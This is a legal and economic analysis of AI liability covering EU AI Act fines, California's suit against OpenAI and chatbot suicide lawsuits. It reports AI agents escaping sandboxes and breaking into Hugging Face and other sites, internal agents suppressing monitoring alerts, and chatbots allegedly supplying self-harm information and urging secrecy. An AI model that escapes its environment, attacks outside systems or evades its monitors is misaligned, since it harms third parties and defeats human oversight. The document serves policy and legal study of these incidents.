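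Suppose the developer in the example earns a quarter of its revenue, $5 billion a year, from selling one model in Europe. Withdrawing that model would cost it almost $14 million in sales a day, so after 44 days it would have lost more than the $600 million maximum fine for refusing. The developer might do better to refuse and pay the fine, except that the Commission would probably treat continued refusal as a further violation, and few European banks or hospitals would keep buying a model that the Commission wanted off the market.

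### What sets the size of a fine

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds or falsifies information, denies access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with less than €500 million in revenue, so a company with €50 million in revenue could be fined up to 30 percent of it.

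In setting the amount, the Commission must consider:

- the nature, gravity and duration of the violation;
- whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate;
- commitments the developer has made, either to the Commission during an inquiry or by signing a code of practice.

The fine must also be effective and dissuasive. The developer can see the preliminary findings and respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

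If the Commission imposed the full 3 percent of revenue, a $600 million fine, the $100 million safeguard from the earlier example would pay for itself by lowering the chance of a fine by about 17 percentage points or more. With a fine of 1 percent, or $200 million, the safeguard would have to lower that chance by at least 50 points.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, AFP reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Only selected developers of the most advanced models received the security questions, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement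 Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

By then the Commission had more pressing cases. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays an October Euronews report that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The change matters because the Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer to a formal request, even if it never proves that the developer's safeguards were inadequate.

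In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation could end without a fine.

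In another incident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). This incident may be easier to judge because a missing report is much simpler to prove than an inadequate safeguard. But it happened before August, and until then the Commission could not fine developers for failing to report, although the Act already required them to.

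Four months is too short to expect a fine, since even a quick case involves preliminary findings and a reply. The AI Office's capacity is a bigger concern. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. According to Uuk's newsletter, a group of nonprofits and researchers has asked EU leaders to fund independent checks of what developers report about themselves. Such checks would raise p in the formula.

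### Whether the Act covers models that escape from tests

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defense regardless of how good their safeguards were, because both incidents happened during tests and the Act exempts much research and testing.

*Article 2*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. This exemption is unlikely to help companies that build models to sell, but the article also exempts any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, except "testing in real world conditions." Recital 25, an introductory note to the Act, confirms that this second exemption includes research aimed at a commercial product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

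Those passages favor the companies. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, designed around the moment a product goes on sale. He said that applying its powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions."

One answer is that the exception for real-world testing should apply, because a model attacking another company's computers is no longer in a laboratory. Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act should not leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. But real-world testing normally means a planned trial, and OpenAI didn't plan to test its models on Hugging Face.

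The Commission has two other arguments. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this by mentioning risks that stem from development. The Commission also told MLex that internal use, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports the second argument, because it excludes models with systemic risk from an exception for models that a company uses only for its own internal processes.

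Pistillo distinguishes testing from internal deployment, in which a company's own staff use a finished model. He thinks the Act arguably doesn't cover testing before internal deployment, but arguably does cover internal deployment itself unless its sole purpose is scientific research. But the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to a company's own use "in the Union," which may not cover a test on American servers.

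The Commission therefore seems to have the strongest case if the model was already on sale in Europe or went on sale later. It could argue that the developer had to manage the model's risks throughout development, and that poor isolation during testing was part of a failure to do so. The Act would be harder to apply to a model that never left the company. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty" and that the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

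If the companies are right, the Act gives developers no reason to isolate models during early tests, because they can't be fined for failing to do so. The Act would also favor developers that keep their most capable models for internal research. Recalling a model after such an incident might not help either. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can announce that it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators could instead restrict models' internet access until the developer fixes the safety problem.

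### Do high ceilings lead to high fines?

The EU already ties fines to revenue under its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. For the most serious violations, the maximum fine is 4 percent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

Privacy fines grew under the GDPR. In October 2018, Britain's privacy regulator fined Facebook £500,000 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the most the older law allowed. In May 2023, Ireland's regulator fined the same company, by then called Meta, €1.2 billion under the GDPR for sending Europeans' data to the United States. In a January 2026 survey, the law firm DLA Piper counted about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines in total. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, imposed more than half of that amount.

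But even the best-known fines were far below the ceiling. The table compares four of them with each company's worldwide revenue in the year before the fine, counting WhatsApp as part of Facebook. The last column shows what the AI developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay if it were fined the same share of its own ceiling.

| Fine | Share of worldwide revenue | Share of the GDPR ceiling | Equivalent AI Act fine in the example |
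|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019: €50 million | 0.04% | 1% | $6 million |
| Amazon, 2021: €746 million | 0.2% | 6% | $35 million |
| WhatsApp, 2021: €225 million | 0.3% | 8% | $45 million |
| Meta, 2023: €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 28% | $170 million |

Of the four fines, only one like Meta's would exceed the cost of the $100 million safeguard, and the safeguard would then have to lower the chance of a fine by about 60 percentage points to pay for itself. Under fines like the other three, the developer would save money by leaving the safeguard out even if it were certain to be fined.

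Regulators have also disagreed about how large fines should be. Britain's regulator announced a £183 million fine for British Airways in 2019 over a data breach, then reduced it to £20 million in 2020 after hearing the airline's case and considering the effects of the pandemic. In the WhatsApp case, Ireland had proposed a fine of at most €50 million, but the European board of privacy regulators made it raise the amount.

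Companies also often pay late. A French digital rights group complained about Amazon in May 2018. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon in July 2021, and a court did not rule on its first appeal until March 2025, almost seven years after the complaint. For a company that could earn 10 percent a year on its money, a $600 million fine due in seven years is equivalent to paying about $310 million today. The safeguard would then have to lower the chance of a fine by nearly a third instead of a sixth.

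The AI Act may avoid some of these delays because the Commission itself enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, while the GDPR leaves most large cases to the country where a company has its European headquarters. But the Commission's competition cases can be slow too. It began investigating Google's shopping search in 2010 and fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017. The Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024.

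Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, compared European firms with similar American ones and found that the European firms stored 26 percent less data two years after the GDPR took effect. Storing less data leaves less to steal or misuse, though the amount stored is not a direct measure of harm to privacy.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that a week after the GDPR took effect, websites shared visitors' data with 15 percent fewer outside technology companies. Websites tended to drop smaller companies, so Google and Facebook gained a larger share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising companies, which regulators examined most closely. This fits the argument that the chance of enforcement matters as much as the maximum fine, which was the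 same for everyone.

Smaller firms seem to have suffered more. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the launch of new ones. All three papers measure the GDPR as a whole, including its consent forms and paperwork, so they can't isolate the effect of the threat of large fines. The AI Act should burden small companies less, because its strictest duties apply only to the most capable models and most startups build on models that someone else trained.

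### Whether large fines keep models out of Europe

Developers can also avoid the EU's fines by not releasing models in the EU. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025. Meta objected mainly to rules on using personal data for training, and Apple mainly to competition law, rather than to the AI Act's fines. But both cases show that large companies will delay products in Europe when they dislike its rules.

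A large developer would lose far more by permanently leaving the European market than it would expect to pay in fines. With a 10 percent chance of the maximum fine, the developer in the example has an expected penalty of $60 million, about 1 percent of the $5 billion it earns in Europe. A small developer might reasonably decide to leave. If it had €2 million in European sales, the same chance of a €15 million fine would mean an expected penalty of €1.5 million, although the Commission would have trouble defending such a fine as proportionate.

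A delayed release can be worthwhile if the developer uses the time to fix a dangerous model. But keeping a model off the European market protects Europeans only from harms that come from using it there. According to MLex, OpenAI's models hacked a German website in an incident that came to light around the start of September. A model does not have to be on sale in Germany to be involved in such an attack.

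## California's lawsuit against OpenAI: older law applied to missing safeguards

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53's reporting duty did not cover the attack. Bonta based his case on two much older laws. The unfair competition law, which dates from the 1930s, lets the state seek a civil penalty for each violation. The public nuisance law, in California's civil code since 1872, lets a court make a defendant remove a danger to the public at its own expense. Neither law mentions AI, so the state has to persuade a judge that rules written for dishonest traders and blocked rivers also cover weak safeguards during a software test.

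### What happened, and what the state alleges

OpenAI and Hugging Face agree on the main events. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face found about 17,600 hostile actions in its logs and estimated that the intrusion lasted two and a half days, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in August that its models had reached the internet despite its controls, and said they had been looking for answers to their test questions.

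The state has not proved its explanation of why this happened. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." He alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, and that it used an environment with exploitable flaws to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes, and learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

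Some of those signs may date from May and June, when, according to the state, OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems and made about 17,000 edits to the website DseWiki. If OpenAI connected these events to its own models before July, it went on testing after a clear warning. If it made the connection only afterward, the events are better evidence of poor monitoring than of a known danger.

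Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the Guardian's report of the figure does not explain what the incidents were, and a loss of control could be anything from an agent briefly reaching the internet to a serious break-in. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time of the suit, according to *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an AI-written summary of the complaint.

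California has had trouble getting information from OpenAI. Bonta served the company with a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that it "failed to substantially comply," according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). He says OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the case survives OpenAI's first objections, the state can ask the judge to order the company to hand over internal records. Those records could reveal violations that the state couldn't prove when it sued, making a penalty more likely.

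### How safety assurances become evidence

California's unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. Courts often decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness, which resembles Hand's comparison of the cost of a precaution with the expected loss. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone believed a misleading statement or lost money because of it.

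Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about how it ran its tests. He says the company repeatedly promised robust monitoring and secure test environments. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety document also involved in the SB 53 dispute, called for continuous monitoring, but the state alleges that OpenAI never put it in place.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's nearly decade-long record of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company understood the danger. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he cites two of its recent publications as well. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

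OpenAI could argue that its general statements about safety were puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Courts usually treat statements such as "we take safety seriously" that way. A promise of continuous monitoring is specific enough to check, but OpenAI could say that it was describing a goal, or the safeguards in its released products. Bonta accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases, so much depends on exactly what the company said about its experimental models.

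OpenAI also made a promise directly to Bonta's office. In October 2025, after long negotiations over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized." A company can't easily dismiss a commitment to a regulator as advertising, although a promise to prioritize safety is rather vague.

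OpenAI could also argue that the US Constitution protects what it says about its research. Nike made a similar argument in California after an activist sued it over allegedly false statements in press releases and letters. Nike had issued them in the 1990s to answer criticism of conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002, the California Supreme Court ruled that the statements were commercial speech, even though they were about how Nike's shoes were made and not the shoes themselves. The state can penalize commercial speech if it is misleading. OpenAI's statements about testing are also about how it makes a product, but a research paper on the limits of monitoring looks much less like advertising than a press release does.

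### How courts count violations

The state has sued two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC, and each faces a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. That is far below SB 53's $1 million maximum, but the total depends on how many violations the court finds, and the statute doesn't define what counts as a violation.

California's courts decide how to count violations case by case. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's supreme court counted the people who heard the false claims rather than each claim they heard. In 1979, an appeals court based the count on the people who read a misleading newspaper advertisement or responded to it, rather than on every copy of the newspaper. When several counties sued the retailer Overstock over misleading price comparisons, the court counted violations by the day and imposed a penalty of about $6.8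 million.

The total penalty can be far higher when the court counts each communication as a violation. In 2022, an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the unfair competition law and a companion false advertising law. It accepted about 242,000 violations at $1,250 each, half the maximum. It also threw out roughly $42 million in penalties for conversations with doctors because the state had not proved what the sales staff said.

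Suppose the developer in the running example, with $20 billion in annual revenue, skips its $100 million safeguard and then loses control of its agents 80 times. If each loss of control is one violation, the maximum penalty is $200,000. With a 10 percent chance of paying, the expected penalty is $20,000. Even if each of the 17,600 actions in an attack like the one on Hugging Face counted as a violation, the maximum would be only $44 million.

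If the court instead counts customers and finds that a million Californians saw a misleading assurance about the developer's testing, the maximum penalty rises to $2.5 billion and the expected penalty to $250 million. The safeguard is then well worth buying, and would still be worth buying at the $1,250 per violation from the Johnson & Johnson case. At the full $2,500, the developer breaks even on the safeguard at 400,000 violations.

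The higher figure is much less certain than it looks. Few people who pay for a chatbot have read a technical document about how its developer monitors experimental models. If the state could prove only that 10,000 customers saw the assurance, the maximum would fall to $25 million. The judge also sets the amount for each violation, based on factors such as seriousness, willfulness and the defendant's wealth, and the constitution forbids excessive fines. A developer deciding on safeguards today can't tell how a court would count violations, and the two counts in the example differ by a factor of 12,500.

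The larger penalty also punishes a developer more for its assurance than for the missing safeguard. If a developer with 80 escapes had promised nothing, no customers would have been misled, and it would owe at most $200,000, counted per incident.

### Public nuisance and the cost of a court order

A public nuisance is a condition that harms or obstructs a whole community, such as factory smoke that fouls a town's air. In California, it must affect a considerable number of people, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. The usual remedy is abatement, which means the defendant pays to remove the nuisance.

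Software testing fits part of this definition well. The classic defendant does something on its own property that endangers people outside, and Bonta describes OpenAI's tests similarly. He argues that governments, businesses and other internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. OpenAI also differs from manufacturers who lost control of a product when they sold it, because it was running the agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face.

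The state will find it harder to show that the danger reached the public as a whole, because Hugging Face is a single company, though many others depend on it. Bonta argues that any product or service that uses a computer system or internet connection could be at risk in a future incident. A judge might find this too speculative, or worry that it would turn every serious security failure into a public nuisance. The state also needs to show that there is still a nuisance to abate. OpenAI can cite the safeguards it has strengthened since July, though Bonta can respond with the company's later disclosures about weak monitoring.

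Besides penalties and abatement, the state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky practices. Those profits would be hard to calculate because experimental models have no paying customers. The state could try to estimate what OpenAI saved by spending less on isolation and monitoring, or what it earned from later models that it finished sooner.

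An order to change its practices could easily cost a developer more than the penalties. Suppose a court tells the developer in the example to install the $100 million safeguard and stop testing new models until it works, which takes three months. If rivals take 5 percent of its sales during those months, it loses another $250 million, for a total of $350 million. Skipping the safeguard would then have a higher expected cost than installing it if the chance of such an order were above about 29 percent. At a 10 percent chance, the expected cost of the order is $35 million, which is less than the cost of the safeguard but 1,750 times the expected penalty under the per-incident count.

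A training pause is plausible. According to the state, OpenAI announced one for its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. OpenAI itself decided when to resume, but a judge could make that decision under a court order.

Such an order is hard to write, however. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a reasonable data security program, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. The ruling does not bind California state courts, but they would face the same problem. A judge could require a particular kind of isolation, which may be obsolete in a year, or require "adequate" isolation and then have to decide what that means in every later dispute.

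An order against OpenAI also leaves its rivals free to keep testing as before. A separate lawsuit might address this. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, and they have to show that the practice cost them money or property. The California Supreme Court made that easier for organizations in 2023, when it ruled that staff time diverted to respond to a harmful practice can count as such a loss.

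### What earlier nuisance suits achieved

States and cities have brought nuisance claims against whole industries before. Those suits raised a great deal of money, but there is less evidence that they made the products safer. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that Florida's suit over ChatGPT also includes a nuisance claim.

The most useful precedent for Bonta is California's lead paint case. Santa Clara County sued former paint manufacturers in 2000, and other cities and counties joined the suit. In 2014, a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead hazards from homes. An appeals court upheld their liability in 2017 because they had promoted lead paint for use inside houses while knowing it was dangerous. However, the court limited the fund to houses built before 1951. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.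 The United States had banned lead paint in homes four decades earlier, so the settlement could fund the cleanup of old hazards but could not change what the companies sold.

The ruling helps Bonta because he also alleges that a company knew of a danger while reassuring the public. But a contractor could remove lead paint from identifiable houses, whereas nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable agent will stay inside its test environment.

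Opioid suits had mixed results in court. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. The same month, a California judge ruled for four drug makers because the local governments suing them had not shown that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions. But in San Francisco's suit against the pharmacy chain Walgreens, a federal judge found the company liable in 2022, and it settled for $230 million. Nationwide, companies agreed to pay more than $50 billion, mostly to avoid further trials. Doctors' opioid prescribing had already fallen by almost half between 2012 and 2020, before most of these settlements, so the payments can't explain that decline.

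In the vaping cases, Juul agreed in 2023 to pay $462 million to six states, including California, and the District of Columbia. It also accepted limits on marketing to young people, which are closer than the payment to what Bonta wants from OpenAI. In national surveys, the share of high school students who vaped fell from 27.5 percent in 2019 to 14.1 percent in 2022. Lawsuits already under way may have made Juul more careful, as may new federal restrictions on flavors and a higher minimum age for buying tobacco. The pandemic also kept many teenagers at home.

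A suit that takes 19 years would be useless for controlling models that developers replace every few months. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but the state would have to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would do serious harm.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company would continue to work with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards.

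Some evidence suggests the problem is common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta said in September that his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

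But OpenAI could still be liable even if other labs had the same failing. In 1932, Hand, the judge in the barge case, held tug owners liable for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them. He reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. That was a negligence case, but a California judge weighing whether OpenAI's tests were unfair or unreasonable could reason the same way. If every lab recognized the danger, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Its better argument may be that no known safeguard would have prevented the attack, and the state will need expert witnesses to rebut that.

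In early December 2026, the case was still at its first stage, and no court had decided whether any of Bonta's allegations were true. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. OpenAI can begin by asking the judge to dismiss the claims, arguing that they fail legally even if the alleged facts are true. That request would give the court its first chance to decide whether nuisance law can apply to a software test.

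### Whether companies will promise less

If a company can owe billions for breaking a promise about safety and very little for never making one, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Nike responded in roughly this way after the 2002 ruling. It withheld its next public report on corporate responsibility and blamed the lawsuit, which it settled in 2003 for $1.5 million. But in 2005, Nike published a new report and, for the first time, a list of more than 700 factories that made its products. Customers and activists still wanted the information, and refusing to give it made a company look as though it was hiding something.

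The largest AI developers have less freedom to stop making public statements than Nike had, because SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks. But they can drop the blog posts and voluntary commitments that the law doesn't require. How much they drop may depend on which of Bonta's claims succeeds. If the court rules that OpenAI deceived the public, other companies would mainly learn to choose their words carefully. But if it finds that the tests themselves were unfair or a public nuisance, a rival that ran tests the same way could be liable even if it had promised nothing, so staying silent would protect it much less.

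The state's use of OpenAI's warnings is more worrying than its use of the promises. A developer that publishes research on how its models evade monitoring helps other companies fix the same weakness, but it now has reason to fear that a complaint will cite that research against it. Developers have a similar reason to avoid counting incidents. OpenAI's alleged admission of more than 80 losses of control became one of the most widely reported parts of the case, and a developer that never looked for such incidents would have had no number to disclose. Bonta can limit this effect by asking for lower penalties when a company discloses a failure promptly and in full, since judges already consider willfulness and seriousness when they set the amount.

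## Chatbots that harmed users: damages suits and penalties per violation

Since October 2024, dozens of families and users have sued chatbot developers for damages, blaming the chatbots for suicides and other harm. The two best-known cases, against Character.AI and OpenAI, have so far led to one confidential settlement and no trial. Legislators have also tried to make developers pay $1,000 to $100,000 per violation for lacking particular safeguards.

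### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or people the users invent. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, started using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) takes its account of the facts from Garcia's complaint, which a judge has to assume is true at that stage. Within a couple of months Setzer depended on the app, mainly on characters from *Game of Thrones*, whose conversations with him became romantic and sexual. He also talked to a character presented as a licensed therapist. His real therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Setzer's parents took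 away his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged messages with one of the characters moments before his death.

Garcia said the app lacked ordinary safeguards such as age checks, an adequate way to report problems, and a filter for indecent content. Until August 2024, it was rated for users aged 12 and over. The characters stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted they were real people. She sued for product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, among other claims.

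The companies replied that Character.AI was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that Garcia could bring product claims over the app's design choices, such as the missing age check, but not over ideas expressed in the conversations. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which the court treated Lyft's driver app as a product, after a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app's design for distracting the driver.

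Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He is right about some features, such as a character that claims to be human, which is both a design choice and a statement. But a missing age check is a fault whatever the characters say. If other courts follow Conway, developers will have a clear reason to fix account settings but a weaker one to train a model not to say harmful things.

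The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output because users had a right to receive it. Conway let them raise their users' rights but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She drew on Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that an AI tool's decisions might not express any human's choice. Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong because speech is stringing words together. The free-speech group FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the analysis cursory and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

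No appeals court reviewed the ruling, because a defendant usually can't appeal such a ruling straight away and the parties settled in January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered all the remaining defendants, who also settled with other families. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

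Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked*, found no admission of liability in the filings and no details of the terms. Accepting secrecy to avoid a trial may have been reasonable for the families, but the secrecy weakens deterrence because a rival deciding whether to check users' ages can't find out how much the lack of a check cost Character.AI.

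### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note.

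The complaint is unusually specific about guardrails because OpenAI publishes the rules its models are meant to follow. ChatGPT originally refused to answer questions about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation." The model was still not supposed to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April.

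According to figures from the complaint reproduced by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but the conversations continued. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the allegation that OpenAI used the same kind of technology to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to do so for self-harm.

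That comparison could be the most damaging part of the case. In Hand's formula, the burden of a precaution is small if the company already owns the software and uses it for something else. The main drawback would be ending some conversations that were harmless or even helpful.

The family's claims include strict product liability and negligence, each based on defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and violation of California's unfair competition law. Besides damages, the parents want the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, add parental controls, and automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also want quarterly audits by an independent monitor, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*.

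OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said in its answer to the lawsuit that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was also blaming Raine for breaking its terms of use.

A hundred referrals are evidence that a safeguard was working, but they don't establish that it was adequate if the chatbot was also supplying the information Raine asked for. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in longer ones. A jury would want to know when the company learned this, since Raine's exchanges were long.

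A jury may not hear the case for years. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a judge could take charge. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits and said lawyers expected 50 or more. The new judge approved a team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law, a group that represents some of the families, announced three further suits in October.

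Suits on this scale could be expensive for developers. Suppose the developer in the running example pays an average of $10 million to each family that wins or settles. Fifty payments would cost it $500 million, or 500 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A $100 million safeguard would cover its cost by preventing ten such payments. But if only one harmed family in five sues and receives a payment, the safeguard would have to prevent harm to 50 families to cover its cost.

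### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court. The suit combines the product claims families bring with the deception claims states bring. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, lists claims for unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraud.

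The state says the free version of ChatGPT does not verify ages, and that OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It also alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o to about a week to launch a day before Google announced a rival model. OpenAI advertised "always-on teen safety protections" to parents, and the company's own assurances are part of the evidence, as in California's suit over the Hugging Face attack.

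Florida is seeking damages, court orders, OpenAI's profits from the alleged practices, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times the maximum under California's unfair competition law. To get the penalties, it has to show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of its residents under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted each child as one violation, the maximum penalty for 10,000 children would be $100 million, the cost of the safeguard in the example. If OpenAI had a 10 percent chance of paying, the expected penalty would match that cost at 100,000 children.

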